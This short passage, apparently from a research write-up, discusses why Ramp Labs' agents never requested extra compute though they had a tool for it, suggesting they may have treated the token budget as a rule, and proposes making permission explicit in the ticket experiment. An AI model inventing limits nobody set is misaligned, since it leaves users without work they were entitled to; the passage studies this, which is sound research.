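The agent must also know that it is allowed to take the extra compute. Ramp Labs' agents never asked for more tokens, although they had a tool for it. They may not have understood how more tokens would help, or they may have treated the budget as a rule. If both versions of the ticket experiment explicitly allowed the agent to take extra compute, obedience would be a less likely reason for refusing it.
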